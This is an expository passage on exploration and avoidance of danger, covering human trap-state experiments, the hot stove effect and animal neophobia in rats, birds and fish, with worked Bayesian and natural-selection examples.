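### Traps that people can leave

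In 2025, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* reported an experiment on exploration with setbacks, in which 57 people had to find a goal worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. They got no reward or hint of progress until they reached it. Some states were "trap states", and one part of the environment responded to actions at random.

During the first search, the share of time people spent in the trap states fell by roughly 10 to 19 percentage points between the first half and the second. They learned to avoid the traps before receiving any reward, so their exploration was not purely random. But people could leave these states, which made them more like the pit that takes many steps to escape than the ski valley without a lift. People learned which states to avoid by entering them.

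The participants also spent more and more of their time in the random part, where there was always something new to see. The entropy-seeking agents behaved similarly when they stayed beside an unpredictable dispenser. If a dangerous place is also full of novelty, people's interest in it could work against their caution.

### Bad first experiences

Someone can also avoid an option because of bad luck early on. Learners repeat whatever has worked, so they stop collecting evidence about options that haven't. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They proposed it as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations resist change because they dislike risk.

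The same asymmetry left the gambler with the wrong machine in the earlier example. It can affect most learners even if the new option is just as good as the old one. Suppose a new restaurant is exactly as good on average as a familiar one, and each meal there is as likely to be better than average as worse by the same amount. A diner keeps going as long as her average experience there is better than at the familiar restaurant. Half of diners give up after one meal, 82% within ten meals and 94% within a hundred. Those who leave all think the restaurant is worse than it is, and they won't get the evidence to correct that belief.

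An observer might conclude that these diners dislike variety, although each is indifferent to risk and has only followed her own experience. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to learners who choose a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it. They still get less evidence about the options they underestimate, so a bias remains.

Optimism is a good remedy for the hot stove effect, because a bonus for uncertainty leads the diner to try the restaurant again after a bad meal. Players in the horizon task might likewise give a machine another chance after one bad payout. Optimism is a much worse approach when a mushroom has made someone seriously ill. She may just have eaten a spoiled specimen, but avoiding a safe kind of mushroom would deprive her of only one food, while eating a poisonous one again could kill her.

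The effect doesn't protect people from rare dangers, though, because people who take a small risk and survive become more confident, just as the Bayesian agents did. A bad first experience discourages people most reliably when bad results are common, and people would probably have noticed those dangers anyway.

### From lost points to mortal danger

Experimenters can't ethically expose people to a real risk of death, so they use points and small payments. Schulz and colleagues paid each participant $1 plus a bonus of at most $1. Spread over nine rounds, the bonus is at most about 11 cents per round, which is roughly what a player could lose by crossing the red line. People were cautious even with so little at stake. They may be far more cautious when their lives are at risk, or they may panic or refuse to think about the danger, and the game can't show which.

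Players who crossed the threshold started again in the next round, like the race car after a failed episode. They were also told exactly where the threshold was, whereas a hiker on an unfamiliar slope may not know that there is one.

It is also unclear whether people's behaviour in these games predicts what they do elsewhere. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* found in 2025 that researchers can measure people's exploration strategies across three common slot-machine tasks, but these measures were unrelated to personality and psychiatric assessments.

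The biggest gap concerns small probabilities. Suppose one option is 99.96% safe and another is 99.6% safe. Schulz and colleagues' best model, with the noise they estimated for the risky rounds of their second experiment, would choose the safer option only about 51% of the time. That is sensible in a game of ten choices, where either option would almost certainly let the player finish the round. But if crossing the threshold meant death and a person faced the same choice a thousand times, she would have a 67% chance of surviving by always choosing the safer option and a 2% chance by always choosing the other. So even if a model predicts people's choices well in the game, we can't infer from it whether they would notice the difference if their survival depended on it.

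## Studies of how animals treat novelty and danger

Wild animals often face choices in which a mistake could kill them. A rat that finds unfamiliar food may get a good meal or swallow poison. Many animals hesitate in such situations. Biologists use the word neophobia for avoiding or hesitating at new objects, foods, places or cues.

### How researchers measure neophobia

Researchers usually test an animal's response to novelty by timing how long it takes to touch familiar food, then repeating the test with an unfamiliar object beside the food. The animal's score is the difference between the two times. In *Constitutive gene expression differs in three brain regions important for cognition*, 15 house sparrows took 94 seconds on average to feed normally and 1,031 seconds with a new object at the dish. The object mattered a great deal, since the birds waited 2,275 seconds beside a keychain but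 only 212 beside an egg.

*Street smart* points out that a long delay may reflect a more general fear rather than a fear of novelty. Hunger also affects the result, because poorly fed animals tend to take more risks. An animal that is wary of new objects may not be wary of new places. In *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, sparrows' delays in the two kinds of test were not significantly correlated.

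In *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026) argue that nothing seems completely new to an animal, because its brain immediately compares each thing with past experience. An animal that fell ill after eating one food may therefore avoid another that resembles it. If they are right, animals are more like the algorithms that compare a new lever's features with those of familiar levers than like R-MAX, which initially treats all untried actions alike.

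### New objects in familiar places

The zoologist S. A. Barnett introduced the term neophobia in a 1958 paper on wild and laboratory rats. Wild rats of the species that live alongside people usually avoid a block of wood left where they forage. Yet they readily explore a place that has just become accessible, even if it contains a strange object, and avoid such an object only in a place they already know.

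Wallace and Barnett (1990), in *Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat, Rattus rattus*, studied this reaction in rats from the roof of a university building. Each rat lived in a maze with four arms, two of which held its food and water. The other two arms had been empty for a week when the researchers put small metal or glass objects in them. Most of the eight rats then took longer to enter those arms, and for some the delay persisted through all 12 days of trials. Once a rat had gone in, though, it visited as often and stayed as long as before. For a second group of 16 rats, the researchers replaced a familiar object with a different one, and the rats entered as quickly as usual.

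The pattern makes sense if the danger comes from people, because setting a trap adds an object to a place the rats know. Wallace and Barnett report that only rats of species living alongside people show prolonged avoidance of new objects, which fits the suggestion that the reaction evolved where people killed many rats.

### A small first meal

*Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* (Modlinska and Stryjek, 2016) describes how a rat approaches new food. The rat stretches its neck towards the food, sniffs, takes a small sample and moves away. It eats more later if nothing bad happens, but avoids that food in future if it falls ill. According to *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*, rats can form this aversion when the ill effects come up to six hours after eating, which often makes traditional pest control less effective.

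Suppose 5 g of a poisoned bait kills a rat and anything over 0.5 g makes it ill. A rat that eats 20 g, roughly a day's food, dies, while one that eats 1 g falls ill, recovers and avoids the bait afterwards. Both rats have tested whether the bait is poisonous, but eating less made the second rat's test reversible, so it can use what it learned.

Sampling works only if small doses cause symptoms. If the bait causes none below 4.5 g, a rat that doubles its portion every night can eat 1, 2 and 4 g without trouble and then die from 8 g, even if its body clears each portion before the next. If the poison kills at 1 g, the rat dies from its first portion. Sampling also helps little if symptoms take two days to appear, because the rat may have eaten a fatal amount by then. Like the Mars rover's method, sampling depends on danger increasing gradually.

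Sampling can also make a rat too cautious. If it catches an infection just after trying a harmless food, it may never eat that food again, which is another case of the hot stove effect.

Some rats show little fear of new food. Modlinska and Stryjek studied a colony of about 50 on a farm near Warsaw, where the available food changed constantly and nobody had tried to control the rats for four years. In their first experiment, the rats could take two ordinary pellets and one coated in a spice such as cinnamon. They took the spiced pellet last in 11 of 15 trials. In the second, they were slower to take spiced pellets on the first day, but the delay was no longer detectable by the third day.

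Modlinska and Stryjek see this as support for the idea that rats in highly changeable surroundings do not have food neophobia. But the rats carried the pellets away, so the cameras could not record the size of their first meals. A rat could have taken a pellet to its nest and eaten only a little at first. The study also had no comparison colony in a more stable place.

### Dangerous lives and narrow diets

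Russell Greenberg and Claudia Mettke-Hofmann proposed the dangerous niche hypothesis. According to it, if neophobia protects animals, species that face more unknown dangers should have more of it. Greenberg also proposed the neophobia threshold hypothesis, according to which a species that uses many foods and habitats benefits from exploring, so it should be less neophobic than a specialist.

Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues (2002) compared 61 parrot species and found that insect-eaters were more neophobic than plant-eaters, possibly because insects can be toxic. Miller, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids*, tested 241 birds from 10 species of the crow family at 10 laboratories. Species were less wary of new objects if they used cities, lived in family groups, formed large flocks or specialised in storing particular foods. Hunting live prey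 and living on an island made no detectable difference. For new foods, only flock size mattered, and species that form large flocks were warier.

These results don't clearly favour either hypothesis. Cities offer many new resources and may have fewer predators, so both hypotheses can explain why urban species are less wary. The comparison also involved only five urban species and five others. Most species lived at one laboratory, which makes it hard to separate the effects of species and laboratory. Two laboratories tested pinyon jays, and the birds' delays differed between the laboratories.

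In a later and much larger study, *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) tested 1,439 birds of 136 species. According to the University of Exeter's *Major new study discovers diet and migratory behaviour shape neophobia*, grebes and flamingos hesitated most, while falcons and pheasants were among the least hesitant.

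| Difference between species | Estimated change in delay caused by a new object | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more type of food in the diet | 62 seconds shorter | 13 to 109 seconds shorter |
| Non-migratory instead of migratory | 136 seconds shorter | 6 to 275 seconds shorter |

By this estimate, a species that eats five types of food hesitates about four minutes less than one that eats a single type. This supports the neophobia threshold hypothesis, although avoiding new foods could also cause a species to have a narrow diet. The migration result supports the dangerous niche hypothesis, because migrants pass through many places without time to learn the local dangers.

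The evidence on migration is weaker than the evidence on diet. Migration only just passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and it was one of eight ecological factors the researchers tested. If none of the factors had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing by luck would be about one in three. However, *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic* had already found the same difference between migratory blackbirds and their resident relatives, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

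The larger study gave less support to the corvid result about cities, because species that use human settlements were no less neophobic than species that avoid them.

### Fish in dangerous water

Predation varies from place to place and year to year, so a fixed level of fear would often be too high or too low. Brown, Ferrari and colleagues (2013), in *Phenotypically plastic neophobia*, point out that most prey species depend on experience to defend themselves. But a fish that learns about a predator by meeting it may be killed in the encounter. *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses* describes neophobia as a way to avoid unfamiliar threats without this risk.

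Brown and colleagues proposed that animals adjust their neophobia to the amount of danger around them. Experimenters can test this by adding alarm cues, chemicals from injured fish, to the water. *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues, 2024) found that higher background risk made zebrafish more anxious and warier of unknown cues that might come from a predator. According to OUPblog, wild aquatic prey from waters with many kinds of predators strongly avoid a new cue, while the same species from safer waters are indifferent to it.

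A Bayesian fish would behave in much the same way. Suppose that fleeing from an unfamiliar smell loses the fish 1 unit of food, while ignoring a predator does harm equivalent to losing 50. The fish should flee if the chance of a predator is above 2%, so it should keep feeding if 1% of unfamiliar smells come from predators and flee if 10% do.

Alarm cues also give fish evidence that was unavailable to the surviving Bayesian agents, since a fish that smells an injured neighbour learns about the danger without being the victim.

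Crane and Ferrari (2017) combined the results of many such studies in a meta-analysis, *Patterns of predator neophobia*. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples. For example, if one group of fish hides for 30 seconds on average and another for 20, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds in each, g is about 1.

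Crane and Ferrari separated baseline neophobia from the extra neophobia that a treatment induces. They found that every type of treatment increased neophobia, but brain lesions had a stronger effect than predation risk or social isolation. Greater wariness alone therefore does not show that an animal has assessed a danger correctly. The fish experiments are more convincing on this point because the fish became warier in response to relevant evidence.

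### Curiosity, youth and company

Animals also seek novelty. Sheldon (1969) found that animals in an unfamiliar environment preferred a familiar stimulus, but came to prefer new ones once they had got used to the environment. Wild rats do almost the opposite, exploring new places but avoiding new objects in familiar places. Sheldon noted a similar conflict in earlier research, in which animals mostly approached novelty in laboratory studies but more often avoided it in field studies.

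The effect of age on wariness of novelty varies among bird species. Young animals might be expected to explore more, since they know less and have longer to use what they learn, like the slot-machine players with six choices left instead of one. In *Neophobia and innovation in Critically Endangered Bali myna, Leucopsar rothschildi*, juvenile birds did approach food sooner than adults. The review *Development of cognition in corvids* reports that neophobia increases between the juvenile and sub-adult stages in ravens and carrion crows, but that juvenile ʻalalā, or Hawaiian crows, are more neophobic than adults.

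Parents may make curiosity safer by taking some of the risks themselves. Miller, Lambert and colleagues cite a study of carrion crow families in which dominant breeding males approached new food before their partners and young did. The young could then watch what happened, much as a learner can watch a mentor. This doesn't show that protection makes young animals more curious, which researchers would have to test by comparing young animals with and without a parent nearby.

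Capuchin monkeys are more willing to accept a new food when other monkeys are present or have handled it. But in the study of 136 species, birds in groups generally took longer to feed beside a new object than birds on their own, perhaps because each waited for another to go first. Waiting makes sense if the birds can see what happens to the first one to feed, but one of them still has to take that risk.

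### What a lineage can learn from deaths

A rat can't learn from its own death, but such deaths can make the next generation warier. Suppose that 10% of the rats in a town are born wary and the rest bold, and that young rats take after their parents. In each generation, poisoned bait kills 10% of the wary rats and 50% of the bold ones before they breed. The ratio of wary to bold rats is multiplied by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, each generation. Wary rats make up 54% of the population after four generations and 92% after eight.

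The calculation of how selection changes the share of bold rats has the same form as Bayes' rule, with survival rates in place of the probabilities of the evidence. Even if every surviving bold rat has had only good experiences with new food, the population becomes more cautious because the bold rats that died leave no offspring. Selection can therefore give an animal a prior about dangers that it could not safely discover by trial.

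Some fears seem to be inherited this way. Young rats, for example, fear the smell of fox urine. Dorfman and colleagues argue that an animal with no experience is safer fearing every long, slithering creature than only one venomous species. These fears then narrow as the animal learns which things are harmless. The rover, by contrast, got its initial restrictions from its designers.

The evidence that selection shaped neophobia in general is suggestive but indirect. Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula cite several studies in which laboratory rats were less neophobic than wild ones, as we would expect if breeding in safe conditions had weakened the fear. But the two groups also grow up in different conditions, which could also explain the difference. In the 2025 bird study, individuals differed consistently in how long they hesitated beside new objects, with a repeatability of 0.52 on a scale from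 0 to 1. That figure sets an upper limit on the inherited share of the variation, but doesn't establish that any of it is inherited.

An inherited prior also reflects past dangers, which may not include the next one. Modlinska and Stryjek describe a rat population that had lived on an island without human influence for more than a century. When researchers tested ways of exterminating them, the rats showed no neophobic reaction to the bait.

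Selection favours whatever balance between caution and exploration produces the most descendants, even if many individuals die. It doesn't favour unlimited caution, because an animal that starves while avoiding new food leaves no offspring. In the example of the town, the bait kills 46% of the rats in the first generation. Unlike a population, which can recover from such losses, a single learner can't learn from a fatal mistake, so its prior has to come from the experience of others.
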